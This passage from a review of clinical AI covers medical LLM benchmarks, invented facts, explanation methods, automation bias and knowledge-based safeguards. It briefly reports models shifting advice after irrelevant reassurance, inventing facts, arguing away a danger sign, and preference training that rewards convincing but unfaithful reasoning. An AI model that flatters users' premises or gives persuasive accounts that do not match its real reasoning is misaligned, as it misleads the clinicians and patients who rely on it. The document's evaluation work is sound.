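OpenAI's models led all six categories on this OpenAI benchmark. But Gemini 4 Argon had the highest combined score across InclusionMed's five benchmarks, with 49.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 45.1. OpenAI's rubrics may suit its own models, or its models may be better at the kind of question in this benchmark.

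The PhysicianBench benchmark requires a model to retrieve information from a simulated patient record, place orders and document them. The model succeeds on a case only if it passes every check. About half of the failed checks for the ten leading models concerned clinical reasoning. The rest included faulty orders and notes, which a test of answers alone would not reveal.

### Invented facts, false premises and false confidence

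A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by its sources. Wu and colleagues cite work in which models confidently described medical images that nobody had given them. Bean and colleagues found a related error: a model gave a British user part of an American phone number, then recommended calling Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, which is useless in Britain.

It is hard to say how common invented facts are. In InclusionMed's own test of 312 diagnostic cases, an answer with an unsupported diagnostic claim fails even if the diagnosis is correct. But the score combines these failures with wrong diagnoses.

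LLMs may also accept a user's mistake. If a doctor writes that a patient's kidneys are fine when the record shows an eGFR of 27, a safe system should flag the contradiction. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the milder influence of reassurance from friends or relatives. In cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such reassurance and 3.3% without it. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the recommendations that shifted after reassurance remained acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect in clear-cut cases. These results suggest that irrelevant reassurance has some influence, but they do not establish how often a model would accept a plainly false statement about a patient.

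False confidence makes the other errors harder to catch. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health's answer identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but followed this with a fluent argument that the findings did not prove respiratory failure. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models' responses in that study included an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

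### Why a good model may not help its user

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases. These participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using the models did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

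In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began by giving the model only part of the relevant information, and fewer than half of these added more later. Participants then overlooked or rejected correct suggestions from the models. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. Gathering information is one of the benchmarking elements that FDA proposed in August 2026, but a maker would need real users to test it properly. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

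Examination scores predicted users' performance no better. The team picked 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

This is less surprising given what an examination leaves out. The question already contains the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether the model can gather them. The right answer is among the options, whereas a model writing a treatment plan can omit a necessary test or referral. Questions usually carry equal weight, whether a mistake would cause a rash or a death. Nobody has to understand the answer and act on it. A low score is still a good reason to reject a model, but most current models score so highly that examinations no longer distinguish between them.

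Doctors gain more from LLMs than the public did in Bean and colleagues' study, though less than they could. Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans in both sets of cases that allowed AI, but still scored below leading LLMs working alone. With the supplied chatbot, they averaged fewer than two messages per case and left out many appropriate suggestions. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the LLMs wrote, so the physicians had also thought of things that the model missed. However, the rubric favors long, complete plans, and the doctors may have left out some things because they seemed too obvious to write down.

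### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they write. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice. Officers must read a red alert before continuing, but they still make every decision themselves.

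The system reviews work the officer is already doing, so the officer doesn't have to think of a question or describe the patient to a chatbot. An earlier version ran only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult in 2025. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

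Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that staff initially ignored more than 35% of critical warnings. Following the alerts might have prevented two patients' deaths.

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Of the 103 clinical officers randomised, 52 had the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

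According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reviewers who did not know which group a record came from found that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better in the AI group. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and no serious adverse events in the trial were linked to the tool.

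The trial did not establish whether better decisions made patients healthier. Treatment failures were so rare that it recorded only about 200. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. WEMU also reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was also not statistically significant. This figure does not match the raw rates, though a statistical adjustment might explain the gap. The same report describes a four-month-old boy who was seen for a cold. An alert about his fast heart rate led an officer to examine him more closely. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool cost four cents per patient.

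### Which errors a rule could catch

Some of these failures break a rule that someone could write down in advance, but detecting others requires judgement or noticing that something is missing.

| Failure | A rule that could catch it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Recalculate the dose from weight and kidney function | A wrong weight or eGFR in the input |
| Invented fact | Look up the phone number, drug or reference | A false statement that the record does not contradict |
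| Harmful advice | After a severe infusion reaction, block the next dose until a specialist approves it | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Under-triage | Treat laboratory signs of ketoacidosis as an emergency | Patients who report only symptoms |
| False premise | Compare the user's statement with the record | A relative's reassurance |
| Omitted action | Require the steps in a guideline's checklist | Unusual cases with no checklist |
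| False confidence | None that checks the wording alone | Most cases; developers have to measure calibration |

Dose arithmetic is the best candidate for an explicit rule, because a formula gives the same result every time. The crisis banner is another, since a developer could require it whenever a message mentions suicidal thoughts, whatever the blood results. Recognising such thoughts in the patient's own words may still require a learned model. Developers could easily write a rule for the asthma case without test results, but doctors would first have to agree on the right answer.

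A rule that only vetoes bad recommendations can't prevent errors of omission, such as failing to order an essential test. On NOHARM's cases, even a perfect veto would have prevented fewer than one in five severe errors. The share could be higher for a program that only orders drugs, because more of the danger lies in what it recommends.

Checklists can catch omissions when the condition is common and the guideline is clear. Before AI Consult, Penda used decision trees in its record system for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also making other improvements. The trees did little for history-taking, diagnosis or the many patients whose problems they did not cover. NOHARM needed a list of 4,249 possible actions for just 100 cases, so nobody could write a checklist for every patient in advance.

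For such patients, a second learned model may be more useful than a rule. Wu and colleagues found that plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's plan than when it reviewed its own. The benefit depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

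## What clinicians ask of explanations, and whether explanations prevent errors

When neither a rule nor a second model catches an error, usually only the clinician who reads the output can still stop it. Developers add explanations partly to help clinicians catch such errors. The expectation is that a pharmacist who can see why a program cleared a metformin order will notice when the reason is wrong. Researchers have tested this several times, with mostly discouraging results.

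### What clinicians say they want

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm that predicted a cardiac arrest within minutes in a patient they had not been worried about. The four from the emergency department imagined a triage program that gave a high-risk score to a patient who seemed well.

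The clinicians wanted to know which facts about this patient had produced the alarm, so they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and what information the model had not used, such as part of the patient's history. They expected any model to be wrong sometimes and could accept that if they knew where it performed badly and why. An explanation also had to lead to an action, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test. Age might strongly affect the prediction, for example, but showing it doesn't help if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

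The clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This use can conflict with catching errors, because a persuasive justification makes a wrong decision harder to challenge.

Newer interviews had similar results. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart-care professionals three explanations of one prediction, a high risk that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse. Twelve preferred a bar chart of how much each blood value had contributed. Several also asked for normal ranges and trends. One cardiologist said that an 83% risk meant little on its own, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient.

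Ten of the 15 participants said the chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. Such agreement is a poor test of an explanation, since a wrong prediction can come with reasons that a doctor would expect. Two experienced cardiologists had also checked the explanations for plausibility before the interviews, so the study could not show whether participants would have noticed a bad one. Preference studies also tend to be small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, on COVID-19 admissions, had ten participants.

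### How the main kinds of explanation work

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The commonest method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

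Suppose the learned model from the metformin example has two inputs, an eGFR of 27 and an age of 82. Without either input, it predicts a 5% chance that a pharmacist will cancel the order. It predicts 70% with the eGFR alone, 15% with the age alone, and 94% with both. The eGFR raises the prediction by 65 points if it is added first and 79 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 72. Age adds 10 or 24 points, so its share is 17. The shares add up to 89 points, the full rise from 5% to 94%.

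Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. This can create impossible patients, such as one with excellent kidney function and the blood creatinine of someone on dialysis. Even an exact attribution describes the model, not the disease. For the pneumonia models, it would have listed asthma as lowering the risk of death. A doctor could have questioned that, but only if asthma was among the few inputs shown on the screen.

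A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the prediction, for example "with an eGFR of 48, the program would not have flagged this order". Doctors may mistake this for treatment advice. Raising a blood value to the suggested level would change the model's output, but it might not help the patient.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. In one common approach, the software calculates how much a small change to each part of the picture would alter the output, then colours the parts with the largest effect. The map marks a location but doesn't identify the finding, so a bright patch over the heart could mean that the network responded to an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or the exposure quality.

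A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. To explain one prediction, the software:

1. makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record;
2. runs the complex model on each copy;
3. trains a small decision tree to reproduce those outputs;
4. displays the branch of the tree that applies to the patient, as a rule.

Fidelity measures how well the tree reproduces the complex model's outputs. It does not measure whether either of them is right about the patient.

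Some models, such as a short decision tree or the additive pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues trained, need no surrogate because people can read them directly. The explanation is the model's own calculation, so it is necessarily faithful.

LLMs can write out their reasoning as a chain of thought. Sim and Chen describe prompts that make a model break a problem into intermediate steps before it answers. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer, but they need not include everything that affected it. Developers often train LLMs further on human preferences. People rank several answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and training then favours answers that this network scores highly. People can judge whether reasoning is coherent, but they cannot see whether it matches the model's computation, so this training can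 reward a convincing account whether or not it is true. The ChatGPT Health answer about an asthma patient identified a dangerous sign but then gave reasons for discounting it, which shows how little a sensible-looking step may constrain the conclusion.

### Readable models, false hope or tested accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model of the opaque one. If the two agreed for every patient, the simpler one would be enough, but if they disagree for some, the doctor does not know which patients those are. The pneumonia results support her argument, since the additive model was about as accurate as the old neural network.

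People sometimes use Rudin's argument to support models she might well reject. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a paper on detecting thickened heart muscle from electrical recordings, cites her preference for readable models over after-the-fact explanations but then relies on SHAP, an after-the-fact explanation method.

The best reply to Rudin is that a readable model needs inputs that each mean something on their own, such as an eGFR. Individual pixels in an X-ray don't, so the image first has to be converted into findings such as "enlarged heart", which generally takes a neural network.

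Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors call explanations of single predictions a false hope. A heat map can highlight the right part of the lung even when the network misreads what is there, and a doctor who sees it is inclined to assume that the network noticed what a doctor would. Ghassemi and her co-authors prefer thorough validation, but validation measures average performance, and a pharmacist has to decide about one order. If the program displays the line of the letter that contains the eGFR, the pharmacist can use it to check that order. Their objection does not really apply here, because the line is evidence about the patient and not a claim about how the network works.

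The philosopher Alex John London argues that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials although nobody knew how, and plausible theories have often misled medicine. The comparison between models and drugs is strongest when the evidence for both is equally good. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, but developers often test a model only against old records. The pneumonia networks passed that kind of test. A drug also has the same composition in every hospital, while the revised Epic sepsis model performed quite differently across four health systems.

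Rudin's argument is stronger than London's when the inputs are a modest number of laboratory values and diagnoses. For images and free text, often no readable model is similarly accurate, and London's demand for testing is more convincing, as long as the tests include the clinicians who will use the output. Experiments can determine whether explanations help those clinicians.

### Experiments with wrong predictions

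Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays.

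Some of the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map could see that the model had responded to bones instead of lungs.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not prevent this drop. On these figures, the average loss from one biased prediction cancels the gain from two or three sound ones.

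Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. Someone who does not know what the colours represent cannot conclude anything from coloured bones. The participants were not radiologists and worked from written cases rather than with patients, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The study also tested only heat maps. It is still strong evidence against relying on explanations to help clinicians notice a biased model.

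Heat maps add little even when the predictions are good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

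Haas and colleagues cite a more favourable result, in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than radiologists who saw only the predictions. Those with heat maps also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. These two findings are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose clinicians see 100 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, and that they decide correctly whenever they accept a right output or reject a wrong one:

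| | Output alone | Output with explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right outputs accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 92 of 120 (77%) | 98 of 120 (82%) |

The explanation makes people more willing to agree with the program. Overall accuracy improves because most outputs are right, but the number of wrong outputs that reach patients rises by half. This is automation bias, and a study that reports only accuracy will miss it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not have detected it because its participants saw only correct advice. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends tests with different types of AI error.

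### When the explanation itself is wrong

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying et al., 2026) tested explanations for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. Eight doctors in China chose doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart: without AI, with the recommended dose, and with the dose plus a list of the factors behind it. Three specialists had agreed on reference doses.

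| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the dose was not statistically significant, although the doctors became more confident. The doctors all went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

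In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but replaced the explanation with a scrambled one, without telling the doctors. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, with the greatest harm among junior doctors. A bad explanation can therefore make good advice less useful. The experiment did not test a wrong dose with a plausible explanation, which is a more dangerous combination.

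### What medical knowledge adds to an explanation

He and colleagues' explanations are themselves a kind of hybrid, because medical rules help to write them. The method fits a surrogate with coefficients *α* to the dosing network by minimising a quantity of this form:

$$L(\alpha) = \sum_m w_m \cdot \text{error}(\alpha \cdot x_m,\; y_m) + \sum_k \lambda_k C_k(\alpha)$$

The first sum measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the network's doses *y* for altered patients *x*, with weights *w*. Each *C* in the second sum is a penalty for breaking a medical constraint, such as "a rise in blood glucose should not lower the dose". The larger *λ* is, the more the explanation has to follow medical knowledge, even where the network does not.

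One patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the glucose reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the constraint, the explanation was that it raised the dose. The network and its recommendation were the same in both cases. The constraint corrected the explanation if the surrogate had been wrong, but hid a dangerous fault if the network really did respond in the wrong direction.

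Experts judged 52.5% of the original items and 74.3% of the constrained items fully correct. But they compared the items with medical knowledge, not with the network's behaviour, so their ratings are not evidence that the items are faithful to the network.

Doctor XAI uses medical knowledge at a safer step. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe it as a surrogate method for a neural network that predicts diagnoses from a patient's earlier visits. When it makes altered copies of a patient's history, it uses ICD-9, a hierarchy of diagnosis codes, to remove or change related diagnoses together. A record may contain several codes for kidney disease. If the software deleted only one, the others would still give the network the same information, and kidney disease would seem not to affect the prediction.

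The ontology affects which queries the method sends to the network, but the network's outputs still determine the answers. Fidelity was higher with the ontology than without it and reached 0.89 at best, where 1 means perfect agreement with the network. Matching outputs does not prove that the tree and the network rely on the same information. If nearly all patients with diabetes take metformin, a tree that splits on the diagnosis can imitate a network that responds to the drug.

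A related method, TREPAN Reloaded, extracts one decision tree for a whole network and uses an ontology to favour splits that make medical sense. The white paper describes having fewer spurious patterns in the tree as an advantage, but it may be a disadvantage for an auditor. If a network has learned to recognise the hospital from its X-rays, a tree that omits this spurious pattern hides the fault the auditor most needs to find.

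Editable rules let clinicians change a model as well as read its explanation. In work by Ngan and colleagues that the white paper summarises, software extracts rules from a network trained on chest X-rays, using groups of the network's image filters to represent concepts. Clinicians then review the rules and can build an alternative model that uses only the concepts relevant to the diagnosis. However, the names given to these concepts may be inaccurate. The researchers found no guarantee that a group of filters corresponds to a medically relevant region unless experts deliberately define one. A rule about "the heart border" may therefore depend on something else that tends to appear there. An edited model also needs fresh testing.

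Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, go furthest towards explaining predictions in ordinary language. Their system predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. An LLM then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's notes, SNOMED CT concepts and a table of clinical thresholds. They instruct the LLM not to mention SHAP or the model's internal mechanics.

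These explanations scored 0.807 on what the paper calls human-aligned criteria, compared with 0.558 for SHAP alone. No clinicians took part, as another LLM gave the scores. Broken down, they show where the gain came from:

| Criterion | SHAP | NEURON's text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

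The judging LLM rated the text much more plausible and useful but hardly more faithful. The text also mixes facts that influenced the prediction with facts from the notes that did not, so a doctor who reads that acute respiratory failure "further complicates the clinical picture" cannot tell whether it affected the risk score. Part of the ontology's contribution reaches the predictor as a list of 32 numbers per admission, which the text cannot translate into medical terms. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the LLM still added information that was not in its sources. In some runs, a smaller LLM wrongly wrote that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine. The researchers' next steps include a study with clinicians.

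### Testing whether an explanation helps users reject wrong outputs

A developer or hospital can test this before relying on explanations as a safeguard:

1. Check faithfulness without any users. If the explanation cites an eGFR of 27, change the value to 80 and run the model again. The output should change. Then change things the explanation did not mention, such as the hospital's name. The output should stay the same. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an explanation should change noticeably when the prediction does, and should not vary with details of the software's design.
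2. Collect wrong outputs from a silent trial, and add errors from the hazard list that were too rare to appear in it. Include some that look medically reasonable. Mix them with right outputs, because people who expect every case to be a trap become unusually suspicious.
3. Recruit the people who will use the system, and give them only the training and time they would have at work.
4. Assign them at random to see the output alone, the output with its explanation, or the output with a scrambled explanation. If the scrambled version works as well as the real one, the content of the explanation is not what helps. Nobody should see the same patient twice.
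5. Ask for a decision before and after the output appears. This distinguishes people whom the program misled from people who would have made the mistake anyway.
6. Report the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of right outputs rejected, as two separate figures, along with time taken and confidence. Higher confidence in wrong decisions is a reason for concern even if accuracy has not changed.

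The main comparison needs more people than most studies of explanations have had. Suppose clinicians accept 50% of wrong outputs when they see no explanation, and the developer hopes explanations will lower this to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 385 independent judgements of wrong outputs in each group. If each clinician judges ten wrong outputs, with a correlation of 0.1 between those judgements, the number rises to about 730 per group by the formula for effective sample size, which means 73 clinicians per group.

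Before the trial, the developer should decide how large a reduction in errors would justify showing the explanation. If the trial does not find a reduction that large, a simpler display may do better. For the metformin checker, this could be an enlarged image of the line in the letter where the LLM found the eGFR, next to the number it extracted. A pharmacist who sees 27 in the image and 72 beside it can spot the error without knowing how the LLM works.

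## Choosing how medical knowledge enters a hybrid system

A pharmacist can catch a misread eGFR by comparing it with the letter, but only if they look. Developers can also build medical knowledge into the system, so that the learned model makes fewer errors or a program stops some of them. They can use the knowledge to train the model, add it to the text the model receives, or check the model's output against it. The choice matters most when the model's output conflicts with the knowledge, because in several of these designs the model's output overrides the knowledge.

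### How much power the knowledge has

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review, describe a hybrid by its learned part, its knowledge part and the mechanism that connects them. The mechanism matters because two systems can contain the same LLM and the same metformin rule, yet only one of them may be able to stop the LLM from breaking the rule. The review sorts hybrids into four patterns, from the least symbolic power to the most:

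| Pattern | How it might work for metformin | If the LLM's output conflicts with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | The LLM extracts the drug and the eGFR, and a program processes them | The program accepts whatever the LLM extracted |
| Rule-guided generation | The developer puts the rule in the prompt | The LLM may ignore the rule |
| Knowledge retrieval | Software looks up metformin in a knowledge graph and adds the results to the prompt | The LLM may ignore the results |
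| Iterative validation | A program checks the LLM's advice against the rule | The program rejects the advice, and the LLM tries again or the system abstains |

This ranking reflects how much control the medical knowledge has over the LLM's output, which is different from its control over the patient's treatment. The review's definitions would probably put the metformin checker in the weakest group, because its rule cannot reject an eGFR that the LLM has misread. But once the rule has an eGFR, it has complete control over the metformin order.

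Another way to classify hybrids is by how their parts connect. In a May 2026 keynote, *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems*, van Harmelen reduced about 40 systems to variants of five basic architectures. The published analysis, *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025), covers 68 systems and also arrives at five. It uses diagrams of standard building blocks, which help developers recognise the same design under different names. Someone judging safety first needs to know which part controls the other, but the standard diagrams do not show this, as *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) points out.

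Gorenshtein and colleagues leave out systems that use medical knowledge only during training. Developers should still consider this approach, because it adds no delay when the system is in use.

### Penalties and monotonic constraints

Developers can add a penalty for breaking a medical rule to a learned model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. Jia and colleagues used this method to penalise sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment.

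Suppose that pharmacists cancelled 80% of a hospital's past metformin orders for patients with an eGFR below 30. The other 20% went through by mistake or for reasons nobody recorded. A network trained on these records will predict a cancellation probability of about 80% for such patients. To bring it closer to 100%, the developers use this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i:\,eGFR_i<30}(1-p_i)$$

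Here *N* is the number of orders, *p* is the predicted probability of cancellation, and *y* is 1 if the pharmacist cancelled the order and 0 if not. The first sum measures prediction error. The second adds a penalty, weighted by *λ*, whenever the prediction for a patient below 30 is less than 100%.

If the network gives all these patients the same probability, training settles where *p* − 0.8 = *λp*(1 − *p*). With no penalty, *p* is 80%. It rises to 89% when *λ* is 1 and 98% when *λ* is 10, but never reaches 100%, because the orders that went through pull it down. If the program blocks only orders above 90%, setting *λ* to 1 improves the predictions but blocks none of these orders.

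A larger *λ* would fix that, but it could also raise the predictions for patients with an eGFR of 31, since networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The penalty applies only to patients in the training data, so it guarantees nothing about a new patient with an unusual record.

Akande, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Graph–Neurosymbolic Neural Networks for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, built logical rules into a network for intensive care data and report that this substantially reduced rule violations but did not eliminate them. Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Supporting Chronic Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring*, measured adherence to medical protocols as well as accuracy. Other developers should do the same, because a model can become more accurate without following the protocol more closely. Magnini and colleagues also tested what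 happens when the data or the rules get worse. Training with knowledge can have benefits besides safety. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a system for extracting evidence from clinical trial papers that matched the leading methods with less training data.

A monotonic constraint is stricter than a penalty because it allows the prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, it could prevent the predicted probability of cancelling metformin from falling as kidney function gets worse. Software that builds decision trees can enforce the constraint by rejecting any split that violates it, and some neural networks can do so by keeping certain weights non-negative. The constraint then holds for every possible patient, including those unlike anyone in the training data.

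But the constraint controls only the direction of an input's effect, not its size. A model that predicted a 5% chance of cancellation at an eGFR of 90 and 6% at 27 would satisfy the constraint and still clear the dangerous order. For the pneumonia models, a constraint that asthma must not lower the risk of death would probably have set asthma's effect to zero rather than making it raise the risk, because the data linked asthma to a lower risk. The method also does not suit inputs such as blood potassium, where both low and high values are harmful.

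### Preference training with a knowledge graph

For LLMs, developers can use medical knowledge to choose which answers training should favour. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open LLM, and a graph of 847,392 medical concepts. Doctors did not have to rank any answers. Instead, the procedure was as follows:

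1. The LLM writes eight answers to a clinical question.
2. Software finds the medical terms in each answer and links them to concepts in the graph.
3. A scoring program, which includes a neural network trained on the graph, rates how safe each answer is.
4. Two of the answers form a pair, and training makes the better-rated one more likely and the other less likely.

The team ran five rounds, with fresh answers from the updated LLM each time. The score is a product of three factors:

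$$s = S_{hom} \cdot \sigma(S_{path}) \cdot (1 - P_{int})$$

The first factor is high if the answer is compatible with keeping the patient's body within normal limits. The second measures how plausible the graph's links between the concepts are, and *P*<sub>int</sub> is the severity of the worst drug interaction. Because the factors are multiplied, one serious interaction is enough to give an otherwise good answer a low score. If two answers both get 0.9 on the first two factors, but the worst interaction has a severity of 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other, their scores are 0.73 and 0.08.

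Abdullah and colleagues tested the result on 500 invented scenarios. All the systems below use Mistral-7B except GPT-4:

| System | Answers that pass the graph-based score | Answers that pass a separate rule checker | Answers with an impossible claim, according to physicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preference training on human rankings | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Document retrieval | 78.3% | 74.2% | not tested |
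| Rule checker with up to three retries | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 80.6% | 78.2% | not tested |
| Preference training with the graph | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

The first column is weak evidence, because the trained model had spent five rounds learning to get high marks from the same scoring program. The rule checker is more independent, but it and the graph both draw on DrugBank, a database of drugs, so both could miss an interaction that isn't in DrugBank. The physicians' ratings are the best evidence, but they cover only 100 answers per system. The fall from 14.1% to 5.1% is encouraging, but the difference between 9.8% and 5.1% could easily be due to chance.

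Even by its own score, the trained model failed in 9.2% of scenarios, and about 20 of the 500 answers had moderate to severe violations. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that nothing checks the model's answers once it is in use, and they recommend adding a check. They have not tested the model on real clinical notes, and they report that gaps in the graph were the largest source of the remaining errors, mostly in cancer care, where treatments change quickly.

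To add a new drug, developers have to retrain the scoring network and repeat all the rounds. The reported computing time for the full process is 42.6 GPU-hours, which is affordable, but retesting the new model would probably cost a hospital more.

### Rules in the prompt

The easiest way to add medical knowledge is to write a rule into the prompt, such as "Do not recommend metformin if the eGFR is below 30," which a developer can change in a minute. An LLM calculates each next word from everything in the prompt, so the rule makes compliant advice more likely. But a line in the patient's record, which is also in the prompt, may have more influence than the rule, for example "has taken metformin for years without problems."

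In one study that Gorenshtein and colleagues include, researchers added a decision tree from an infectious disease guideline to the prompt. The average adherence score rose from 1.1 to 2.0 out of 2, but the study used only 39 invented patients, too few to rule out a failure rate of 7%.

LLMs also become less reliable as the number of rules grows. Handschuh and colleagues tested synthetic intake protocols with 4 to 96 questions. With the rules in the prompt, the LLM decided at least 58 of 60 runs correctly at each length up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. Of the 50 errors at those two longest lengths, 45 were unsafe. When a rule engine applied the rules and the LLM handled only the language, all 770 runs were correct.

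Developers can instead restrict the words an LLM can produce. One system in the review, built for traditional Chinese medicine, blocks any medicine that is not in its dictionary. This guarantees only that the medicines it prescribes exist. Its prescriptions had an *F*<sub>1</sub> score of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the baseline.

### Retrieval from a knowledge graph

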